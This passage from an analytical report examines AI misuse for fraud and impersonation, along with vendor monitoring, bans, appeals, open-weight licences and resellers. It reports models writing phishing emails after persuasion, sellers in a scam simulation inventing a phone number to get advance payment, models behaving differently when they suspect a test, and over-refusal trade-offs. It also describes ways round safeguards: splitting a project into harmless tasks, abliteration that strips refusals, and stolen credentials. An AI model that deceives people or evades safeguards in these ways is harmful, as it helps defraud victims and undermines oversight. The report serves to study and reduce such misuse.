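The application maker can add a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The studio could use one to stop its sales bot from claiming to be human. But a system prompt can also weaken a model's safeguards, as when the dating-app studio told Claude to stay in persona. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts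 that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. This matters for impersonation because it may consist of many small lies.

A model's behaviour can differ from its vendor's usage policy for several reasons. When a vendor changes its policy, a model it has already trained will behave as before unless the vendor retrains it or changes the instructions and filters around it. The policy may also depend on facts the model has no access to, such as whether the broadcaster signed a release. Chance also affects whether a model refuses. Reuters found that Grok refused to write an email designed to take older people's life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that less restrictive companies have an advantage in attracting users, so vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid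 strict refusals.

### Answering too much and refusing too much

A model or filter can err by answering a request that the policy forbids or by refusing one that the policy allows. Many filters give each request a risk score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden requests but also more allowed ones.

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 requests for sales messages, of which 100 are for scams. These numbers are invented:

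| Filter setting | Scam requests answered | Honest requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 25% |
| Medium | 15 of 100 | 150 of 9,900 | 64% |
| Strict | 5 of 100 | 900 of 9,900 | 90% |

The strict filter stops ten more scam requests than the medium one but turns away 750 more honest customers. It catches 95% of the scams, but most of its refusals are mistakes because honest requests are so much more common.

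Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show a milder version of this trade-off. The company tested single requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, the harmless rate rose to 99.53%, which eliminated about nine-tenths of the harmful responses, but the model also refused 0.34% of benign requests.

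A studio that builds on the API doesn't get Anthropic's Claude.ai instructions, so it has to write its own. It should test the finished product with forbidden and legitimate requests, and repeat each one several times because the answers vary. The studio can't use these percentages to judge how the model handles fraud in particular, because they are averages and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the previous model came from questions about illegal drugs.

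Better training can reduce both harmful responses and refusals of benign requests. Without a system prompt, the earlier Claude Fable 5 gave harmless responses more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and refused fewer benign requests. But new models don't always improve on both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared as software agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

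Vendors can tolerate more wrongful refusals in some subjects than in others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company deliberately made Fable 5's additional safeguards cautious, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, a less capable model answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the independent tester Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests.

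A fraud filter that strict would block too much ordinary business to be usable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biology, but not fraud, as areas covered by the additional safeguards on the newer Fable. Fraudsters also don't need the strongest models. None of the scams that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved Fable or Mythos.

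### Tests of phishing and fraud advice

Early benchmarks mostly gave models a single, plainly harmful request and counted the refusals. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, an exception from 2023, one model played a con artist and tried to persuade another to hand over some of an imaginary $100. But the benchmark measured how persuasive the first model was, not whether that model would refuse to take part in a real scam.

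In 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) for phishing emails aimed at older people. Most refused when the reporters made the purpose clear, but all of them produced deceptive emails after some persuasion. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters, said people can "always bypass" such safeguards.

The reporters chose nine of the most convincing emails from several dozen, and Heiding sent a selection to each of 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked on a link. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails for a study of online behaviour, which may have made them more or less cautious than usual. The test included no human-written emails, so it showed that chatbots could write phishing emails that worked on some people, but not that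 those emails worked better than a scammer's own. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters shared the results with the company.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a much larger test, but without human targets. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each scenario had six stages, from planning to scaling up, with two prompts per stage. One version of the prompts stated a criminal purpose, and the other asked for the same information with an innocent explanation. Another AI model graded the responses on a six-point scale, where 1 was a refusal and 4 was material ready to use in a fraud.

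Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of responses were refusals or offered only generic material, and 5.6% scored 4 or higher. The innocent explanation raised the average score by 0.86 points. It had the largest effect on identity theft, where the average rose from 1.17 (close to total refusal) to 1.89. In the other two scenarios, the models gave slightly more help even when the criminal purpose was explicit, perhaps because advice on gaining someone's trust sounds less criminal than advice on stealing credentials.

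Mai and colleagues concluded that the models gave fraudsters little practical help. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the prompts didn't adapt to the models' replies as a real fraudster would. The study measured advice and materials, but experienced scammers may have less use for advice than for someone to talk to their victims.

### Ten models as marketplace sellers

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested whether models would do that work. Ten current models each played a seller offering free patio furniture online. The system prompt told the seller to discourage the buyer from collecting the furniture and to get them to pay $70 in advance for delivery, or $35 if they hesitated. In the scam this imitates, the furniture never arrives. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.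 Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, making 1,200 across the ten models.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. The table gives results for six of the models, out of 120 conversations each.

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
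| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by refusals alone, Opus 5.5 would seem only slightly safer than GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. But Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which removed the risk without ending the conversation. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other party's money as well as whether the model refuses.

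Recognising the scam helped but did not always prevent it. In 472 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, but the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire argues that the models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk.

Sonnet's reasoning has some basis. The system prompt never mentions a scam, nonexistent furniture or a seller who won't deliver. An honest seller who delivers furniture might give a bot much the same instructions, so some of the 737 payments came after a model followed a plausible, if pushy, sales brief. The conversations with the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, are better evidence of deception. In 16 of them, Kimi invented a phone number, which no honest seller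 would need a bot to do, and the buyer paid every time.

The payment rates also don't predict how people would behave. The buyers knew they were in a simulation, and their prompts specified that they wanted the furniture and what would persuade them to pay. The cost estimate is more useful. Running both sides of every conversation cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's side, so even a $35 scam could be profitable.

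### Fake accounts, discrimination and awareness of tests

Anthropic's test for influence operations, which covers some impersonation and moderation evasion, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Some tasks look routine, such as debugging code or editing copy, but Anthropic counts even partial help towards a harmful result as a failure. In these conversations, Fable 5.1 helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations.

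Anthropic publishes more of this information than OpenAI. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card "stingy" by comparison. Outside tests such as Squire's are therefore especially useful for comparing vendors.

Unlawful discrimination seems to be the least tested of the four uses. Anthropic runs a benchmark for stereotyped answers, but it measures the model's own bias, not whether the model would help an employer discriminate. A refusal test for the letting agent's ranking would be hard to design, because a request to sort applicants by ten columns, including postcode, gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. Whether the result is unlawful also depends on data the model may never receive.

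Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little indication of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In Squire's experiment, the models' reasoning was readable in 934 conversations and showed suspicion of a test in 90 of them. Suspicion doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though. Kimi accounted for 32 of those 90 conversations and was still one of the most willing sellers.

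### Projects made of harmless-looking requests

In all of these tests, the model has at least some chance to see the purpose of the request. Someone building a fraudulent product can instead split the work into ordinary tasks that are each acceptable on their own.

Suppose that one software project in 10,000 is a fraudulent dating service, and that every such service needs five components: invented personas, translation, bulk messaging, a payment page and software that notices when users lose interest. Suppose also that each component appears in a tenth of honest projects, independently of the others. About 1,000 honest projects then need a payment page for every fraudulent one that does, so a model asked only for that page should help. But if someone sees all five components in one project, the odds are about ten to one that it is fraudulent.

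Those odds are overestimates for real projects, because the components tend to occur together. An honest companion app might need all five. Even so, a person who sees the whole project has much better evidence than a model that sees one part. Training a model to be more suspicious of payment pages wouldn't close this gap, because the request doesn't contain the missing information.

Research on scientific misconduct illustrates how much the wording of a request affects whether models refuse it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) uses 270 scenarios, each written in one legitimate version and four improper ones, which range from openly to very covertly improper. In earlier tests with the same set, models complied with the most covert version 72% of the time. A similar set for impersonation, moderation evasion, fraud and unlawful discrimination would be valuable because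 it would measure both compliance with improper requests and wrongful refusals of legitimate ones.

Models can sometimes infer a purpose from a series of requests. In the AI Security Institute's test, one model refused because the progression of the conversation "strongly indicates malicious intent", but it provided technical details on another run with the same prompt. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Seeing a whole project in one conversation therefore helps a model detect misuse, but not reliably. A client can also spread the work over separate conversations, accounts and vendors so that no single model sees the whole sequence, though investigators who can link accounts may see more of it.

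Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. But a client can lie in reply, and a model that sees only the conversation can't check the answer independently the way the studio did with the founder's sales agent.

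## Monitoring, bans and appeals

A vendor can review a customer's whole account, compare it with other accounts, and act weeks after the model has answered. Monitoring therefore catches some clients who lied to the studio and the model. It also flags people who have done nothing wrong, and they may struggle to find out why they were flagged.

### From a flag to a sanction

Suppose the property firm's flats don't exist, and its staff use ChatGPT to write to buyers about deposits. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), its automated systems look for violations, and outsiders can report them. OpenAI might also learn of the fraud from another company, whose tip can be better evidence than the ChatGPT conversations. WhatsApp, which gave OpenAI its lead in the Poipet case, carried some of the scammers' conversations and could hear from their victims directly.

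Software finds some violations more easily than others. A program can check a chatbot's name against a list of brands to help find impersonators, but a property firm's chats may not show that its flats are invented. In 2024, OpenAI used classifiers to search its store of custom chatbots for ones posing as known brands. Anthropic runs several classifiers, each a version of Claude that looks for one type of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

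The next step is usually human review. In 2024 OpenAI said that trained staff typically found the violations that could lead to termination, while software recorded each account's violations and sent warnings. Investigators also searched for scams without waiting for a flag. OpenAI now says only that its team "may" review flagged content.

Investigators also need to find the firm's other accounts, because a fraudster who loses one can open another. In the Poipet case, OpenAI banned a whole network and took steps, which it did not describe, to make it harder for the scammers to return. Such steps can fail. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over violent content, and in February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to the Canadian government that the company had a system for spotting repeat offenders (O'Leary, 2026), but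 it discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public.

OpenAI bases its sanctions on the severity of the violation, the user's record and any legal requirements. It can warn users, stop them from sharing content, suspend them temporarily or close their accounts. For some violations, it sends a warning with a deadline for fixing the problem. It lists fraud among the grounds for permanent closure, so the property firm might not get a warning first.

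An AI vendor can sanction a studio for something its client did. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so one dishonest client among twenty sharing a studio's account could put the other nineteen at risk. Recording which client each request came from would let the studio identify the client responsible and show Anthropic that it has acted.

OpenAI suggests developers screen content with its moderation tool. But the examples of harm it gave for the tool in 2024 were harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence. Developers worried about fraud or impersonation will probably need their own checks.

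### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Suppose a vendor has a million accounts, of which 0.5% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Honest accounts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

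About 32% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent, so if the vendor banned every flagged account, it would ban about two honest customers for every fraudster.

Human review could correct most of these mistakes. If reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged frauds and mistakenly confirm 5% of the flagged honest accounts, the vendor bans about 4,275 fraudsters and 500 honest customers, so about 90% of its bans are correct. But at ten minutes per account, the review takes 2,450 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

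The calculation also assumes that reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the detector. A tired reviewer who sees only the flagged passage could mistake a pensioner checking whether a message is a scam for the scammer who wrote it.

### Telling other companies and the police

A ban stops the property firm from using ChatGPT, but the firm can carry on taking deposits. In February 2026 OpenAI said that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Vendors therefore pass on what they find. In its account of the Poipet case, OpenAI says it alerted other companies and the authorities. It doesn't mention alerting the targets, though it may not have known who they were.

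Vendors have more discretion over when to contact the police than these case studies suggest. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the account and about a dozen staff then reviewed the posts. They banned the user but did not tell the police, because they had not found what O'Leary called "credible and imminent planning".

OpenAI has since relaxed that test. Its staff can now refer a case even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it found it today. Van Dort argues that the law should provide a framework for such reports, so that the threshold isn't left to each company.

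The letter deals with violence and sets no threshold for fraud. "Imminent" would be a poor test for fraud, since the property firm may have been taking deposits for months by the time a vendor notices. Evidence that real people are sending money would be a better reason to call the police. A vendor may not have that evidence, but a payment company often will, which is another reason for companies to share information.

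### What the ban totals show

Anthropic (2026) publishes how many accounts it bans each half-year, how many appeals it receives and how many of them succeed. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
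| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These totals cover every kind of breach, including opening an account from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. They therefore don't separately measure its action against impersonation, moderation evasion, fraud or discrimination.

The basis of the count may also have changed. With the earliest of these totals, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. Its August update (Anthropic, 2025) repeated that wording, but by January 2026 Anthropic (2026) also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not explain why bans then rose almost eightfold in six months. More users, more throwaway accounts or stricter enforcement of the regional rules could all have contributed.

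The success rate of appeals doesn't measure the error rate of bans. In early 2026 there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. People who run hundreds of throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, and some honest users may give up and open an account with a competitor.

Suppose the vendor in the invented example bans all 14,700 flagged accounts, 5% of the honest customers appeal, and all of them win. The vendor would restore about 500 accounts, or 3% of those it banned, although 68% of the bans were wrong. Anthropic's real error rate could be far lower than 68%, but it can't be determined from its figures.

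Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, or about 230 a day. Some of these reversals may have been second chances for people who had broken a rule. The higher success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at correcting them.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. The company separately publishes EU figures, which, unlike Anthropic's totals, are sorted by type of violation. However, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension, and a single piece of content can lead to several actions. The EU figures therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's ban totals.

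Published case studies don't fill the gap, because vendors choose the interesting ones. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse". It has also analysed 832 accounts it banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A similar study of accounts banned for fraud would be more useful than another overall total.

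### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

A ban works badly when the abuser is using somebody else's account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139, which collected exposed customer login credentials from public sources. The group used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, altered what the services could do and resold the access. It also gave buyers instructions for making forbidden content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

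Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 instead of banning the accounts, which would have punished the customers whose credentials the group had taken. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on anti-hacking, copyright and trademark statutes, among other laws. These laws matter because people who use stolen credentials may never have accepted Microsoft's terms, which makes it harder to sue them for breach of contract.

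The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website essential to the operation. The lawsuit also helped the investigation. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group speculated about one another's identities, and several wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else. Others published the lawyers' personal details. The next month Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

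Microsoft calls the reaction evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact among its members". The quarrelling supports that claim about the group but doesn't show that anyone else was deterred. The case took a dedicated crimes unit and outside lawyers, so few vendors could afford to bring one against an ordinary scammer. A lawsuit makes most sense against people who sell access to many others, since removing one supplier cuts off all its customers.

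Stolen credentials are a continuing problem. In one of its September 2026 cases, Anthropic found that extortionists had used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A studio that leaves its key in public code could lose its account over a fraud it knew nothing about. OpenAI asks people who appeal in this situation when they suspect the access occurred and what they have done to secure the account.

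### Bans without clear reasons

Vendors make mistakes, sometimes on a large scale. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI incorrectly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts. It announced a fix in under three hours but was still finding affected users that evening, according to status messages in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

Appealing may have made matters worse for some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Madbaron (2026) complained that an immediate appeal had failed, while users who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not reopen a final decision, and later added that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually.

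Outsiders can't tell who is right about that account. But a rule against reopening final decisions is hard to defend when the vendor has just found a fault in its own system. OpenAI should at least re-examine appeals it rejected shortly before or during such a fault.

Other users complain that they never learned what they had done. A subscriber of more than three years wrote in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions* that OpenAI suspended their account four days after they renewed and answered every appeal with an automated message. In 2024 OpenAI said that a human agent reviewed appeals against termination. Under its current policy, it "may" notify users of the details and reasons, although it tells them on its help pages to look for the reason in the notice.

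Anthropic faced similar complaints in October 2026. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it used verification for security and compliance, but had not publicly addressed these cases or confirmed that nationality was the reason for the bans.

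Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, but that would not obviously apply to a Russian citizen in New Zealand. It also refers to violations of its terms, which could cover other reasons. Without an explanation, the subscriber can't tell whether to send proof of address, dispute a rule or give up.

Vendors have good reason to keep ban notices brief, because a detailed explanation would teach fraudsters what to avoid. But they can name the rule without revealing how they detected the violation. A notice such as "We closed this account for suspected fraud, based on messages sent between 3 and 9 March" would help an honest studio find the client responsible while giving a fraudster almost no new information.

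Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It warns that replies are taking longer than usual, and a studio with a product in daily use could lose its clients while it waits.

### Reading private conversations

In every human review, a stranger reads something the customer may have thought was private. In the property firm's case, the logs would also contain messages from buyers, who never dealt with OpenAI or agreed to its terms.

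O'Leary wrote that OpenAI tries to identify signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of "the vast majority" of users, who behave responsibly. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers pressed the company to do more, and it promised to review the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. Lowering them might help the company find another killer, but planned killings are much rarer than fraud, so an even larger share of the people flagged would be innocent, such as novelists or people describing a nightmare.

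Governments can also demand conversations. OpenAI received 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data such as account details. Anthropic received two requests for content and 20 for other data in the second half of 2025. It provided data in response to both content requests and seven of the others. These numbers are small for services of this size, but they exclude information that vendors volunteer, as OpenAI did after the Poipet bans. If vendors published the number of voluntary referrals and the suspected offences, users could judge how often their conversations reach the police.

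Fraud monitoring could be less intrusive if vendors started with information other than what users write. Fifty new accounts that share a payment card are suspicious whatever their users discuss. A reviewer would still need to read some messages before banning anyone, but could read many fewer.

### Researchers who resemble fraudsters

People who test a vendor's safeguards often have to behave like the people those safeguards are meant to stop. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. Its researchers asked about self-harm and eating disorders, sometimes claiming the answers were for a presentation, and reported the harmful replies through OpenAI's form for EU users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

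The sample was only 20 reports from one account, and none of the conversations was about fraud. The result is still worrying, because a scam victim might use the same form to alert OpenAI. The company says it aims to review reports as quickly as possible and tells people whether it acted "as appropriate".

The researchers' account would have looked to a detection system like a user with a false identity trying to talk the model out of its refusals. Vendors can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since fraudsters would make the same claim. They could let researchers register a project in advance and have a person review any flag on a registered account before suspending it. Advance registration would not suit tests that depend on surprise, so researchers should also be able to recover a banned account by proving the purpose of their work.

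On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this will soon let approved researchers request OpenAI's data to study serious risks to society and whether the company's countermeasures work. Other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Neither right permits researchers to pose as scammers, so OpenAI could still ban those who do.

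### Complaint rights in the European Union

The designation comes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. Article 17 of the act requires services that host users' content to give clear and specific reasons when they suspend or close an account over that content. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to offer a free complaints process and forbids them to decide complaints by software alone.

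People use these rights heavily on social media. Online platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A person banned from ChatGPT would have to find another body that accepts the case.

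It is less clear how much of this protects chatbot users. Anthropic says that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through its complaints process. ChatGPT's new status doesn't settle the matter, because it is based on the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it an open question how far the rules apply to ordinary chats.

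The extra duties also concern risks to the public more than individual complaints. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including those to fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. An auditor might find that OpenAI bans too many honest people, but that finding would not restore any particular account. Anthropic doesn't have these duties, since it calculated that its EU audience in the six months to October 2025 was well below the threshold of 45 million monthly users.

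Studios probably benefit least from these rules. OpenAI's 2025 report under the DSA covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API, and Anthropic's covers only Claude.ai. A studio that loses its API access over a client's fraud must therefore rely mainly on its contract, which may let the vendor suspend it on suspicion alone.

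## Open models, resellers and customers who go elsewhere

A refusal or a ban ends a client's dealings with one company. The property firm with no flats to sell can still download a model and run it on its own computers, buy access through somebody else's account, or find a less strict vendor.

### Licences on downloadable models

An open-weight model runs without the developer's servers, so the developer can't read a customer's requests or close the customer's account. The developer's main formal control is the licence, which may list forbidden uses. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) use standard wording for these lists, and Klyman lists BLOOM and StarCoder 2 among the models released under them. Meta's Llama licence has its own list. In 2024 more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, used the Llama 2 licence.

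Most leading open models of 2026 have no such list. The table draws on a ranking that the software company Onyx updated on 13 October and on licence summaries by Build Fast with AI (2026) and Digital Applied (2026).

| Licence | Models | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.6-27B, Hunyuan Hy3, Step-3.7-Flash, Gemma 4 | None |
| Kimi K3's own licence | Kimi K3 | At least some commercial users need an agreement with the developer |
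| Meta's community licence | Llama 4 | Meta's list of forbidden uses; companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are ordinary software licences that require little more than keeping the copyright notice. A scammer who uses DeepSeek's model commits fraud but doesn't breach the model's licence. OpenAI bans fraud on its own services but has also released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, under a licence that Digital Applied describes as having "no restrictions".

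Any limits in the newer licences may have little to do with harm. Kimi K3's commercial condition, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, protects its developer's business. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objects that Llama's user threshold discriminates against certain groups. That definition also rules out limits on what people use software for, so a developer can't ban fraud in the licence and still call its model open source.

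A studio has to check the license for the exact model it plans to use. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (Laurent, 2026) found that no two of eight vendors' model families had identical licensing, and Build Fast with AI notes that the terms for Qwen3.8 differ between versions.

### Who could sue a later user

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a work without permission, but a contract generally binds only the people who accepted it. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), Meta could sue a company that accepted the Llama licence but might have no claim against a scammer who got the weights from somebody else.

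*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that US copyright law probably doesn't protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, but software sets the weights during training. Even if the developer's choices count as authorship, the weights are likely to be functional, and copyright doesn't protect purely functional things. The code needed to run a model may have better protection, but a user can often run the weights with other software.

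Copyright in the weights still might not make every restriction enforceable. US law distinguishes a condition, which limits the permission to copy, from a covenant, which is an ordinary promise. Breaking a condition can infringe copyright, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A 2008 decision treated terms in an open-source software licence as conditions, but a 2010 ruling required a link between the broken term and the owner's copyright. A rule requiring people who copy software to credit its author has that link, but a ban on fraud probably doesn't, because a scammer and an honest advertiser would make the same copy of the model.

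No court appears to have enforced a model licence's ban on fraud, impersonation or similar conduct. Meta has reportedly taken legal action against Heretic, a tool that strips refusals out of open models, but the claims are not fully public. A developer also has to discover a violation before it can sue, and it has no logs from a model running on someone else's computer.

Developers don't seem to deter even visible licence violations. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 52 web applications built on uncensored open models, which lack effective safeguards. Twenty-five of them used a model commercially although its licence restricted commercial use. The researchers found the applications through public directories, where the models' developers could have found them too.

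### Models without refusals

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. Testing every model on the site was impractical, so they traced how models descended from one another. A model trained from an uncensored one, or on data stripped of refusals, was probably uncensored as well. They tested a random sample of 84 of the models they had identified, and all were uncensored.

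Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A technique called abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals and deletes it, without retraining the model. In tests, it raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from about 13% to 68%. Many people who published abliterated models named the script they had used. They named only six different scripts, all freely available.

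The total of 11,598 overstates the choice of models, because about three-quarters were compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. The study also provides little evidence about the four uses, since most of the 52 applications offered erotic role-play and the others offered uncensored chat, storytelling or help with hacking. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 relevant listings, some of which taught readers to build their own substitutes for criminal chatbots. These findings are good evidence that unrestricted models are easy to get, but they don't show how many fraudsters get one.

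### Buying access through a reseller

A studio that buys Claude through a cloud company has to follow both that company's policy and Anthropic's, which expressly covers customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers. A clearly labelled spoof of a politician, for example, may be acceptable to Anthropic but break AWS's rule on likenesses, in which case the studio has to follow the stricter policy or buy the model elsewhere.

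The studio may also struggle to find out what the rules are. Klyman noted that developers' contracts with distributors often contain use restrictions, but it was unclear how far those contracts changed the published policies. Copies of these policies can also go out of date. The data company Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's usage policy with a changelog that ends in October 2025. A customer who relies on it would miss the later change that extended human review from high-stakes decisions to actions.

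OpenAI's business terms forbid customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced an approval rule for services that offer direct access to its models, which gives it a chance to ask how those services screen their customers. The rule exempts applications but doesn't define how much an application must add to qualify. A chat app that forwards every message unchanged could claim the exemption, although it gives its users almost the same access as a reseller would.

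Anthropic bans reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. It also forbids customers to provide access to anyone it has previously banned, which matters more to studios. If the dating-app company hired the studio after being banned, the studio could lose its own account by giving the company a product that runs on Claude. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of banned customers, so the studio would have to ask the client and get the answer in writing.

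Unauthorised resellers ignore all of this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab into "transfer stations", which sell access openly on sites such as Taobao and Telegram. They keep prices low by using stolen credentials, substituting other models, and selling customers' prompts and outputs as training data. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, some sellers exploit free credits and startup discounts from cloud companies. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that others send requests through companies' unprotected support bots. If the studio builds a client's support bot without limiting what it will answer, scammers could use it to translate their messages at the client's expense.

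Resellers also make it harder for a vendor to see a whole project. Anthropic found one relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator looking at that account would see their work mixed together. However, closing the account interrupts all of them at once, which is a good reason to pursue relays before individual buyers.

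### What happens after a refusal

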